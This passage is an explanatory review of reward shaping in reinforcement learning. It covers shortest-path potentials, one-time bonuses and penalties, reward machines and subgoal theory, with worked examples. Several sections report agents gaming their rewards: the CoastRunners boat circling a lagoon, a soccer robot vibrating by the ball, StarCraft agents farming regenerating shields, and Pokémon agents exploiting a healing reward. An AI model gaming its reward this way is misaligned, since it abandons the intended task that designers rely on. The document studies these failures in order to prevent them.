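A computer can find the route if it has a map. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly among obstacles. Before training, they used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to calculate the distance to the goal from every point on a three-dimensional grid. The drone received a signed progress reward based on this distance. It needed the map only in training and afterwards flew using a depth camera and measurements of its own motion.

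At 9 m/s, the drone succeeded in 43.75% of flights with the shortest-path reward and in none with a straight-line reward, according to Khabibullaev and Dandekar. They also report that Veviurko and colleagues, using PPO in their mazes, got better results with shortest-path distance than with simple distance, although the results depended on the maze's layout.

These comparisons agree, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the distance itself. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the drone experiment did not separate the effect of the distance from that of the reward's form. Neither experiment used the potential-based form, so the straight-line rewards may have failed partly because they changed which policy was optimal.

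### A controlled comparison on small grids

Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore designed an experiment that changed only the reward. They used two tasks on a 9-by-9 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. A barrier with a single gap crossed the grid, made of wall in one task and lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The layout changed in every episode, and the agent had 324 steps to reach the goal.

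The agent learned with PPO and could see only a small square of the grid, either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. It had no memory. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared these training rewards:

- the task reward alone
- a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by its starting value
- the same potential with the length of the shortest path instead of the straight-line distance
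- a one-sided bonus for getting closer in a straight line

With two smaller variations, this came to 160 runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward. They registered their main comparisons in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering ones afterwards. They scored each run by its average success rate over all of training, from 0 if the agent never succeeded to 1 if it succeeded from the beginning. The table shows the averages.

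| Task and view | Task reward alone | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

With both view sizes, agents with the shortest-path potential learned the lava task faster than the others. Their advantage over agents with the straight-line potential was statistically clear (p = 0.014 with the larger view and 0.010 with the smaller, after correction for multiple comparisons). Their advantage over agents with the task reward alone was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but much clearer with the smaller (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit.

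The reason seems to be that the agents had trouble finding the gap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar looked more closely at five agents trained on the task reward alone with the larger view, and found that most deaths happened early in training. After about 100,000 steps, the agents failed mainly by running out of time, and in 88% of those episodes they had never crossed the line of lava. With the straight-line potential, 23% of test episodes ended this way, compared with 6% for the shortest-path potential. The shortest path always goes through the gap, so rewarding progress along it leads the agent there.

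On the wall task with the larger view, agents already learned quickly from the task reward alone, so there was little for shaping to improve. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower (p = 0.002). The optimal policy was almost exactly the same, so this is good evidence that a misleading potential can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

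The one-sided bonus did even worse. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned either task, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. This is a different kind of failure, because an agent can earn more under this bonus by circling than by reaching the goal. The bonus and the straight-line potential used the same distance, so the different results came from the form of the reward.

Shaping also made the agents die more often early in training. During the first 500,000 steps, agents with the larger view died in the lava in 22.5% of episodes with the task reward alone, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. For agents with the smaller view, the rates were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, because the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. Under the straight-line potential, an agent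 halfway to the goal therefore gained 0.5 by stepping into lava and at most 0.12 by stepping towards the goal. Deaths were probably more frequent under this potential because it also drew agents towards the lava instead of the gap.

Lowering the straight-line potential in cells next to the lava neither sped up learning nor reduced the early deaths. The gap is also next to lava, so the change discouraged agents from taking the only way through.

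On the wall task with the smaller view, seven of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential learned well, but the other three went round in loops and never learned. This result is harder to explain. At first, the cause of the failures seemed to be the small reward that this potential gives on every step, even to an agent that stands still. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time earned a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal earned only 2.11 to 2.14.

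Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turned the small reward for idling into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so that reward can't be the whole cause. They suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to estimate its future reward accurately when that reward depends on its position on the whole map, or that the software's automatic rescaling of rewards may have interfered. They tested neither possibility, and the cause is still unknown.

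They had also expected that shaping might help more when the agent could see less, but found no clear sign of this. The experiment used only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, with ten runs for each combination, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The shortest-path potential also gave the agent information about parts of the map it couldn't see, and the experiment did not test whether providing that information directly would have helped as much.

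### Learning the distance without a map

A computer can find shortest paths on a 9-by-9 grid in almost no time, even when the layout changes every episode. Without a map, the designer has to learn the distance from experience.

Hlynsson and Wiskott trained a neural network to predict how soon the agent would reach the goal, using episodes in which the agent acted at random. For a state ten steps before a goal with a reward of 1, the network's target was 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. They used the prediction as a potential and gradually reduced it to zero over training. The shaping helped in the largest of their test environments. But the network can learn only if random behaviour sometimes reaches the goal. Random behaviour also usually takes a much longer route than necessary, so the prediction may be a poor guide to the shortest path.

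A learned distance can also fail to account for obstacles, the mistake it was meant to correct. In *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from experience which goals are easy to reach from which states. A neural network maps each state-action pair to one point in an abstract space and each goal to another, and the agent acts to reduce the distance between the two points. In a U-shaped maze, this distance still tended to favour moving straight at the wall when the space was flat (Euclidean).

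Very deep networks can overcome this, but training them takes a lot of computation. Klein and colleagues instead used a hyperbolic space, in which distances behave more like those between the branches of a tree. Mazes have a similar structure, because nearby places can be far apart along the only path between them. In a U-shaped maze for a simulated humanoid, a hyperbolic agent with 64 network layers stayed at the goal for about 240 time steps, compared with about 100 for a flat-space agent with 1,024 layers. The hyperbolic agent also trained more than 12 times as fast.

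A flat-space agent with 16 layers ran at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal area and fell, while a hyperbolic agent walked round the corner and stood at the goal. Both kinds of agent still had difficulty with goals behind the wall. In an open arena, where the straight line was the right route, the hyperbolic agents did worse than the flat-space ones unless Klein and colleagues made the hyperbolic space almost flat. Their distance measure is also the same in both directions, so it can't represent a drop that the agent can jump down but not climb back up.

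## How one-time bonuses and penalties are built

A designer without a good measure of distance can often name events that must happen on the way to the goal. For example, an agent leaving a locked room must pick up a key and then open a door, and the designer can detect both events without a map. The designer can then give a one-time bonus when each event first occurs, and a one-time penalty when an event the agent should avoid first occurs.

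### Why the bonus comes only once

Without this limit, the agent may earn more reward by repeating the event than by finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell described a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. Parr adds that it never tried to score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, represents this behaviour as a loop between two states, one in which the robot touches the ball and one in which it doesn't.

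Suppose a goal is worth 1, touching the ball is worth 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. An agent that touches the ball on every second step forever gets a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.95²) = 1.03. One that touches it on the first step and scores on the tenth gets 0.1 + 0.63 = 0.73. If only the first touch is rewarded, the agent that keeps touching the ball gets 0.1, while the one that scores still gets 0.73.

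The best-documented case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, but the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI notes that no boat could score as much by completing the course normally, so the problem was the reward rather than the learning.

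DeepMind describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which is a little misleading because OpenAI used the game's unmodified score as the whole reward. If each target had counted only once per race, the agent would have had to leave the lagoon to score more, but it would still have had no particular reason to finish.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour by AI systems, points out that a reward for collecting items along a path can be a sensible incentive or a trap, depending on whether the items reappear. It also describes a less obvious case, in which what reappeared was an enemy's shield. Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to let these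 units recover and then damage them again instead of eliminating them.

A repeatable reward can do harm even when it is too small to change the optimal policy. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) used a grid that the agent had to cross along an invisible path. Each step off the path sent the agent back, and success gave a reward of 1. In one version, the agent also received about 0.0008 whenever it re-entered a tile it already knew. With γ = 0.995, collecting this extra reward at every step forever is worth only 0.16. But five kinds of neural network with memory succeeded in only 2% to 7% of attempts with the extra reward, compared with 14% to 20% without it.

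### Detector, flag, payment and reset

The usual construction needs a test for each event and a flag that records whether the agent has already received the reward for it:

```
at the start of each episode:
    for each event e:
        paid[e] = false

after each step:
    F = 0
    for each event e:
        if e occurred on this step and paid[e] is false:
            F = F + amount[e]
            paid[e] = true
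    give the agent the task reward plus F
```

The amount is positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty. An event that ends the episode, such as a fatal crash, needs no flag because it can't happen twice.

The reset has to come at the start of each episode and at no other time. Without it, the agent would receive each bonus only once in its whole training. Resetting more often could let the agent collect the same bonus repeatedly within an episode. In some games, for example, a character that dies reappears and the episode continues. If the flags were cleared at each death, the agent could collect a bonus, die and collect it again.

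*ELLA* (2021) gives an agent with a complicated instruction a bonus, λ, for completing relevant simpler instructions. Each simple instruction earns at most one bonus per episode, to prevent the kind of circling seen with the bicycle. If the agent then succeeds at the whole task on step N, the method takes the bonuses back at the end of the episode by subtracting λγ^(t−N) for each bonus received on step t.

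In the corridor, an agent that received 0.1 on the third step and reached the goal on the tenth would lose 0.1 × 0.95⁻⁷ = 0.143 on that last step. After discounting, this loss exactly cancels the bonus, so the return is 0.630, the same as under the task reward alone. Successful episodes therefore keep their original ranking. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, so the designer still has to make sure an agent can't earn more by collecting bonuses and failing than by succeeding.

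### Counts, distances and places

When an event is useful several times but not indefinitely, the designer can replace the flag with a counter and stop the reward after a chosen number of occurrences. Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, did this to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. They worked backwards from the pickaxe, listing what each item requires, and estimated how many of each a human player would gather. The agent received a reward for each item up to that number.

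Each kind of item had a base reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on how late in the game a player usually gets it. This was divided by the number of items that counted. The table shows some of the results.

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
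| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | No limit |

Without the division, twenty planks would be worth twenty times as much as the crafting table, and the agent might concentrate on planks. Without the limit, eight crafting tables would be worth as much as a diamond pickaxe. With both, all the items before the first diamond are worth 24 in total, while three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe add 16. Baker and colleagues left diamonds and diamond pickaxes unlimited because they wanted the agent to keep making pickaxes. This makes detection errors matter more. If the detector counted a dropped diamond as new when the agent picked it up again, the agent could collect 8/3 each time.

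The agent still had to explore, even with the item rewards. Baker and colleagues note that human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. Their agent began with skills learned from videos of people playing. When they trained it without an extra term that kept it close to those skills, it learned to collect only the four kinds of item it could already get. The quickest way to get one reward could also make the next harder to reach. For example, an agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe gets stone fastest by digging straight down, but this leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe.

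A designer can also build one-time rewards from the distance to the goal. Rewarding the agent only when it gets closer than ever before in the episode amounts to giving a one-time bonus for each level of closeness. The designer doesn't need a flag for each level, because the smallest distance so far determines which bonuses the agent has received.

The remaining common variant gives a small bonus for each new place the agent visits. Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained an agent on the early part of a long adventure game in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent received a reward of 2 for each completed event, such as winning an important battle, and 0.005 for each map position it visited for the first time in that episode, so 400 new positions were worth as much as one event.

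Without the bonus for new positions, the agent reached none of the milestones that Pleines and colleagues measured. With a bonus ten times as large, just forty new positions gave as much reward as one event, and the agent rarely defeated the first major opponent. It did almost nothing but explore, and avoided even battles and menus to save steps for walking. Many small bonuses can still crowd out the rest of the task, even if each is given only once.

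The same agent also had a repeatable reward for regaining health. Restoring one creature from nothing to full health earned 2.5, more than the reward for an event, and losing health carried no penalty. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur reached the first milestone in 94% of episodes but never reached the second. Pleines and colleagues attribute this to the agents exploiting the healing reward.

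A bonus for new places also requires a way to recognise old ones. Whidden, a co-author of the Pokémon study, had earlier rewarded an agent in the same game for each screen image that differed enough from all the images it had seen. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the agent left its starting room quickly but then stayed in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and characters, because the animations kept producing images that counted as new. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference between images.

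In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested NovelD, a method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but only on the first visit to each state in an episode. NovelD worked well in a grid where the agent had to find a key and open a door. It failed completely when they added random noise to the agent's observations, because the noise made every observation unique, so every visit looked like a first visit.

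Their own method replaces the yes-or-no flag with a measure of how new a state is. It learns to estimate d(x, y), a distance that reflects how long the agent takes to get from x to y, and gives the bonus

b(s_t) = min d(s_k, s_t)

where the minimum runs over all the earlier states s_k in the episode. A state that the agent could easily have reached from somewhere it has already been earns little, even if it looks different. The method kept working under the noise that defeated NovelD.

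### Why the agent needs to know what it has received

With a one-time reward, the same action in the same place can earn different amounts at different times. Suppose the corridor has a one-time bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 5, and the agent observes only which cell it is in. Moving right from cell 4 earns 0.1 the first time and nothing after that. The reward depends on whether the agent has already entered cell 5, which it can't tell from the cell number alone, so the task no longer has the Markov property.

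This can make an ordinary Q-learning agent turn back from the goal. Suppose the agent has always walked straight to the goal, so it has received the bonus every time it moved right from cell 4. Its estimate for that move is 0.1 + 0.95⁵ = 0.874. If it now tries stepping back from cell 5 to cell 4, it learns to value that step at 0.95 × 0.874 = 0.830. This is more than the 0.815 it expects from continuing to the goal, so it starts to turn back. But it has already collected the bonus, so stepping back is worth only 0.735.

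Each crossing without a bonus lowers the agent's estimate for cell 4. Once about one crossing in six has earned nothing, turning back no longer looks better than going on. The agent then walks straight to the goal again and receives the bonus on every crossing, so its estimate rises again. With a fixed step size, its estimates may never settle.

Including the flag in the state fixes this. "Cell 4, bonus available" and "cell 4, bonus received" then have separate, correct estimates of 0.874 and 0.774. In cell 5, the state shows that the bonus is gone, so the agent gains nothing by turning back. But one flag doubles the number of states, and ten independent flags can multiply it by 1,024. A counter with a limit of 20 has 21 possible values, and a bonus for each new place requires a record of every place visited.

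Pleines and colleagues gave their agent this information directly, by letting it observe which events it had completed and a small map, centred on its position, of the places it had visited. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent saw only the game's screen, without a count of the items that had already earned a reward. For some items the screen is a fair substitute, because an agent that sees an iron pickaxe among its tools has evidently received the bonus for making one. The screen is less useful for tracking planks, because they disappear when the agent uses them.

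An agent can also use its own memory to keep track of which bonuses it has collected. Malegaonkar and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of memory on the invisible path, with and without the NovelD bonus. With the bonus, RetNet's success rate rose from 16% to 53% and GatedDeltaNet's from 17% to 59%. Two older designs gained only four or five percentage points, and a network without memory fell from 6% to 4%. This suggests that a first-visit bonus may be useless to an agent that can't remember. It doesn't show that forgotten bonuses were the cause, because the agent also had to remember the path, so a network without memory would have struggled under any reward.

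### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps track of which events have happened. It has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues developed the idea. Malegaonkar and colleagues define the machine by four parts: a set of states U, a starting state u₀, a rule δ_u that gives the next state after an event, and a rule δ_r that gives the reward. A separate labelling function identifies which events occurred on each step, as the detector does in the pseudocode.

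For the locked room, with a one-time bonus of 0.1 each for the key and the door, the machine needs three states:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Agent picks up the key | Key found | 0.1 |
| Key found | Agent picks up the key again | Key found | 0 |
| Key found | Agent opens the door | Door opened | 0.1 |
| Door opened | Either event again | Door opened | 0 |

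The reward machine starts each episode in its first state. It needs no state for "door opened, key not found" because the agent must find the key before opening the door. For ten events in a fixed order, a reward machine needs only eleven states, compared with the 1,024 combinations of ten separate flags.

The agent observes the machine's state, x_t, along with its ordinary observation, o_t. Malegaonkar and colleagues call a machine perfect if

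Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | whole history) = Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, x_t, a_t)

A machine is perfect if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would. The observation and machine state together then have the Markov property, so ordinary algorithms can learn from them. In the corridor, where the agent can see its position, a two-state machine for the bonus in cell 5 is enough. If the agent couldn't see its position, a machine that tracked only the bonus would not be perfect, because the agent still couldn't tell where its next step would lead.

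### Early rewards in city streets

Some one-time rewards depend on distance. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) trained agents to navigate London, Paris and New York using Google Street View panoramas spaced about 10 metres apart. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and an agent that came within 100 metres of its goal received a reward, r_g, and a new goal. The reward was proportional to the length of the shortest route to the goal from where the agent was when the goal was assigned.

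Goals could be kilometres away, so this reward was very sparse. Mirowski and colleagues added early rewards within 200 metres of the goal:

r = max(0, min(1, (200 − d)/100)) × r_g

Here d is the distance to the goal in metres. The agent received half of r_g at 150 metres and nine tenths of it at 110 metres. It could collect each of these rewards only once per panorama, and only if it was getting closer to the goal, so that it would not linger nearby to collect them.

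Mirowski and colleagues concede that the agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path. Under the formula, an agent that heads straight for the goal and passes a panorama every 10 metres, from 190 metres away to 110, earns early rewards totalling 4.5 times r_g before discounting. If it approaches at an angle, so that each panorama is only 5 metres closer than the last, it passes 19 panoramas instead of 9 and earns 9.5 times r_g. Neither restriction applies, because the agent never moves away from the goal or visits the same place twice. The early rewards can lengthen a journey only near its end, and whether such a path exists depends on the streets, but where one does, the advantage could be more than slight.

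The published results don't suggest that the agents wandered much, since the number of steps they took grew in proportion to their straight-line distance from the goal. Mirowski and colleagues also reported only the rewards for reaching goals, so extra early rewards could not inflate the reported scores.

A wider zone of early rewards made learning easier, but the researchers kept the zone small and began training with goals within 500 metres. They worried that an agent trained with a large zone might learn to follow the rising rewards instead of using the description of the goal's location, and so be unable to find the goal once the rewards were removed. This was possible because the network received its previous reward as an input. They also scattered random rewards, or "coins", through the streets to encourage exploration, but these were ineffective on their own.

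### Penalties that apply once

A one-time penalty uses the same code with a negative amount, but applying the penalty once rather than repeatedly can change which route is best. Suppose the corridor is wider and has five slippery cells, which the agent enters on steps four to eight of the direct route. A detour around them takes four extra steps, so it reaches the goal on step 14 and returns 0.95¹³ = 0.513.

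If the designer charges 0.1 the first time the agent enters a slippery cell, crossing returns

0.95⁹ − 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.545

so the agent should cross. If the designer charges 0.1 for every slippery cell, crossing returns

0.95⁹ − 0.1 × (0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵ + 0.95⁶ + 0.95⁷) = 0.242

and the agent should go round.

Part of the difference is that five penalties add up to more than one. A single penalty of more than 0.136, or a penalty of more than 0.030 per cell, would also make going round the better choice. Even if both versions keep a careful agent off the slippery cells, they differ once an agent has stepped onto them by accident.

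Suppose the way round begins at cell 3 and the agent has just slid into cell 4, the first slippery one. A one-time penalty of any size has now been applied, so the rest of the crossing adds no further penalty. Going on is worth 0.774, while turning back and taking the way round is worth 0.569, so the agent should go on. With a penalty of 0.1 per cell, going on is worth only 0.403, so the agent should turn back. A one-time penalty therefore suits harm that can happen only once, such as breaking a vase. If each step on the slippery floor brings another risk of falling, the penalty should apply to each step.

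For the same reason, the agent needs information about whether it has already received the penalty. Without it, the agent may avoid the cells after the penalty no longer applies, or underestimate the penalty for entering them for the first time.

A one-time penalty has the advantage of limiting how much reward an agent can lose by exploring while it learns. In another version of the invisible-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path. An agent that knew the path would never incur this penalty, so the optimal policy was unchanged. But an agent can find the path only by stepping off it, and in an episode of 128 steps the penalties could add up to nearly 1, the reward for success. Without an exploration bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero. With the NovelD bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet again succeeded in more than half of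 their attempts. Malegaonkar and colleagues did not test a one-time penalty, but it would have limited the loss to 1/128 per episode, however often the agent stepped off the path.

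## What one-time bonuses assume about subgoals, and when they change the best route

A one-time bonus removes the incentive to circle, but it can make the wrong route optimal. A designer who rewards subgoals assumes that they lie on a best route to the goal and that the agent should reach them in the order the bonuses encourage. The designer also assumes that reaching one subgoal does not spoil the rest of the task, and that the bonuses are small compared with the goal reward. Small changes to the corridor can make each assumption false.

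### A bonus in a side room

Suppose a side room opens off cell 4, and the agent gets a one-time bonus, b, for reaching a spot two steps inside it. Going in and coming out adds four steps, so the agent gets the bonus on step 6 and reaches the goal on step 14 instead of step 10. The direct walk returns 0.95⁹ = 0.630, while the route through the side room returns

0.95⁵b + 0.95¹³ = 0.774b + 0.513

The detour is therefore better if b is above about 0.151. With a bonus of 0.2, the best agent would succeed in every episode but take 40% more steps than necessary.

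More generally, suppose the goal reward is G, the direct route takes N steps, the detour adds m steps and the bonus comes on step k. The detour is better if

b > Gγ^(N−k)(1 − γ^m)

The factor 1 − γ^m is the share of the goal reward that the agent loses through the delay, and γ^(N−k) accounts for the two rewards arriving at different times. The threshold approaches zero as γ approaches 1, because delay then barely reduces the goal reward. In the corridor, the threshold is 0.038 at γ = 0.99, and without discounting any positive bonus makes the detour worthwhile. If each step instead carries a fixed penalty c and there is no discounting, the condition is b > mc.

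In the corridor, a bonus on the shortest route can't cause a detour, however large the bonus is. The shortest route to the goal is also the shortest route to every cell along it, so an agent that walks straight to the goal collects both rewards as early as possible. Even a bonus of 100 for first entering cell 5 would leave the optimal policy unchanged. The size of a bonus matters when the designer has misjudged where the subgoal is, or when there are other penalties.

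### Subgoals in the wrong order, and subgoals that spoil the task

Suppose the agent starts in cell 2, a key lies in cell 0, and a locked door blocks the way beyond cell 3. Without a bonus, the best route is to fetch the key first, which gets the agent to the goal in 12 steps. Now suppose the designer adds a bonus for first reaching the door, with or without the key. Going to the door before fetching the key takes 14 steps, but the agent collects the bonus at step 1 instead of step 5. This longer route has the higher return if the bonus is above 0.299.

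A reward machine prevents this by giving the door bonus only after the agent has the key. But if the task doesn't require a particular order, enforcing one can cause a detour. The agent may walk past one item to fetch another, then come back for the first, only because the machine rewards them in that order.

Reaching a subgoal can also lower the agent's chance of reaching the goal, as when the Minecraft agent dug down for stone and left its crafting table behind. In the extreme case, the agent can't leave the side room after collecting the bonus. The delay is then infinite, so γ^m is zero and the condition becomes b > Gγ^(N−k), or 0.815 in the corridor. When the subgoal does less harm, a smaller bonus is enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose the agent can pick up an item on step 5 without leaving its route, but carrying it lowers the probability of reaching the goal from 1 to 0.8. This lowers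 the expected return from the goal by 0.2 × 0.630 = 0.126, so the agent should pick up the item if the bonus is above 0.155.

### Taking the bonus and abandoning the goal

If moves are penalized, the best policy may be to collect a bonus and stop. Suppose each move carries a penalty of 0.06, standing still carries none, and the bonus lies four steps behind the start. Walking directly to the goal returns 0.630 − 0.482 = 0.149, so the goal is worth reaching from the start. From the bonus, the goal is 14 steps away. The discounted goal reward is 0.513 and the discounted penalties total 0.615, so the agent does better to stay at the bonus. Taking a bonus of size b and stopping returns 0.857b − 0.223, which beats the direct walk if b is above 0.433.

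A one-time bonus can draw the agent to a subgoal from which the goal is not worth the remaining steps, so the agent stops there. The size of the bonus doesn't affect the decision to stop, because the agent has already collected it. A designer can check for this problem by calculating the return for continuing from each subgoal, without the bonus, and comparing it with the return for stopping there.

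One-time penalties can similarly keep the agent from reaching the goal. If the agent has to pass through cell 5 and moves carry no penalty, staying put is optimal when the one-time penalty for entering that cell exceeds 0.95⁵ = 0.774.

### How much well-placed subgoals can help

In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) analysed subgoals that an agent can reach only once per episode under any policy. In their Pac-Man example, the state includes the remaining food pellets, so the agent can never return to the state in which it ate a particular pellet. A one-time bonus meets the same condition if the state includes a flag that records whether the agent has received it. The theory covers tasks without randomness in which the goal earns a reward of B and each subgoal earns B_I.

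Zhai and colleagues measured the benefit in updates of synchronous value iteration. This method starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly updates all the states at once:

V_{k+1}(s) = max [r(s, a) + γV_k(s_a)]

Here s_a is the state that action a leads to, and the maximum runs over the actions. Each update carries information about rewards one step further back. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, a successful policy is guaranteed after as many updates as there are steps from the start to the goal, which is ten in the corridor.

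In the single-path setting, every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order. The number of value iteration updates then falls to the longest gap between consecutive subgoals, counting the start and goal as subgoals. A one-time bonus in cell 5 reduces it from ten to five, and bonuses in cells 2, 4, 6 and 8 reduce it to two. The agent still takes the shortest route. The benefit is much like that of a shorter reward horizon, but value iteration uses a known model of where every action leads. The theorem is therefore about computation, and doesn't show how long an agent would take to discover the subgoals by trial and error.

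In the multi-path setting, different routes pass through different subgoals, and every route includes at least some minimum number of them. An agent can then succeed by always heading for the nearest subgoal it can reach directly, because it can't return to an old one and will eventually run out. Let h be the smallest number of steps between two subgoals, or between a subgoal and the goal. Zhai and colleagues prove that the agent will head for the nearest subgoal, when it can't reach the goal directly, if

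γ + γ^h ≤ 1 and B/B_I < 1/(1 − γ^h)

This condition is demanding, since it requires the subgoals to be at least 59 steps apart when γ = 0.95 and at least 22 steps apart when γ = 0.9. For cases where γ + γ^h is above 1, the theorem also gives a range of ratios, from 1/(1 − γ^h) to (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h), but no ratio qualifies because the lower limit is larger than the upper one.

A further theorem covers states from which the agent can reach the goal directly. Let d be the distance to the goal and d_I the distance to the nearest subgoal. The agent takes the shortest path to the goal if d < d_I + h − 1 and

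d < d_I + log_{1/γ}[B/(B_I + γ^h B)]

This form applies when B/B_I is at least 1/(1 − γ^h). For smaller ratios, the bracketed expression is (1 − γ^h)B/B_I. If γ = 0.95, subgoals are four steps apart, and bonuses are a tenth of the goal reward, the goal can be at most one step further away than the nearest subgoal. Zhai and colleagues point out that both theorems give sufficient conditions and that agents can succeed under broader ones.

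### Experiments with food, keys and doors

Zhai and colleagues' experiments support the general idea better than their theorems do. In a small Pac-Man game, the agent received a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 training episodes, a Q-learning agent won 0.6% of its games with no reward for food, 78.0% with a reward of 1 per pellet and 93.6% with a reward of 10 per pellet. At the highest food reward, each pellet counted as much as winning, but this did no harm because the agent had to eat every pellet to win.

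A repeatable reward had the opposite effect. When the agent received 1 per pellet and another 1 for every step it survived, it won only 12.9% of games after 2,500 episodes, compared with 98.4% without the survival reward. It concentrated on dodging the ghost and neglected the food. Zhai and colleagues consider OpenAI's rewards for the team battle game Dota 2 a sensible use of the distinction between one-time and repeatable rewards. The agent received 5 for winning, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying an enemy tower, and 0.006 for gaining gold, which a player can do repeatedly.

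Bonuses also sped up learning in small grids. In a maze with a single route, all 100 Q-learning agents with bonuses succeeded after 36 episodes, compared with 10 of 100 without bonuses. In a grid with three routes, each behind a series of locked doors, the agent received a bonus of 2 for picking up a key or opening a door. After 80 episodes, all 100 agents with these bonuses reached the goal, compared with 10 without them. Bonuses had a similar benefit for three deep learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO.

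Another grid, 4-Door, had a short route of 12 steps with few doors and longer routes with more doors. Zhai and colleagues kept the bonus at 2 and compared goal rewards of 10 and 1,000, with γ = 0.9. The table shows the average number of steps the agents took.

| Training episodes | Goal reward of 10 | Goal reward of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 22.7 | 20.9 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
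| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

All the agents succeeded at each of these stages, but the long routes had different causes. Reaching the goal 12 steps sooner adds about 2.25 to the discounted value of a goal reward of 10. By the end of training, every agent with this goal reward took exactly 24 steps and collected 12 in bonuses. This agreement suggests that the bonuses had made the long route optimal.

With a goal reward of 1,000, arriving 12 steps sooner adds about 225, far more than all the bonuses together. The short route was therefore optimal, and the agents took the long one early on because they had not yet learned better. Zhai and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning quickly and finding the shortest path. In this grid, a large enough goal reward made that trade-off temporary, although after first finding a route, the agents needed over 1,000 more episodes to find the short one.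 The theorem about heading for the nearest subgoal can't explain these results because it would require subgoals at least 22 steps apart, and the whole short route was only 12 steps long.

### Counting subgoals in a potential

A designer who can't be sure that the subgoals lie on a best route can put them into a potential function, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell did this in a grid where the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The state recorded which flags the agent had, and Klassen gives the potential as

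Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)·t

Here n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps the whole task needs, not counting detours for mistakes. The formula divides the task into five equal legs, four to the flags and one to the goal, and treats the agent as halfway through its current leg. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag, to −5 after the fourth.

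This grid had no discounting, so the agent received a shaping reward of 10 once for each flag, the last 5 for reaching the goal, and none for any other step. These ordinary one-time bonuses were safe because every successful episode had to collect all of them and so received the same total. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* reports that the agent learned to visit the series of goals faster with a potential that estimated the value of each state. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, since the simple formula is less accurate when the legs differ in length.

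Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, obtained their subgoals from people who were not experts in the tasks. They used the potential

Φ(h) = η·c(h)

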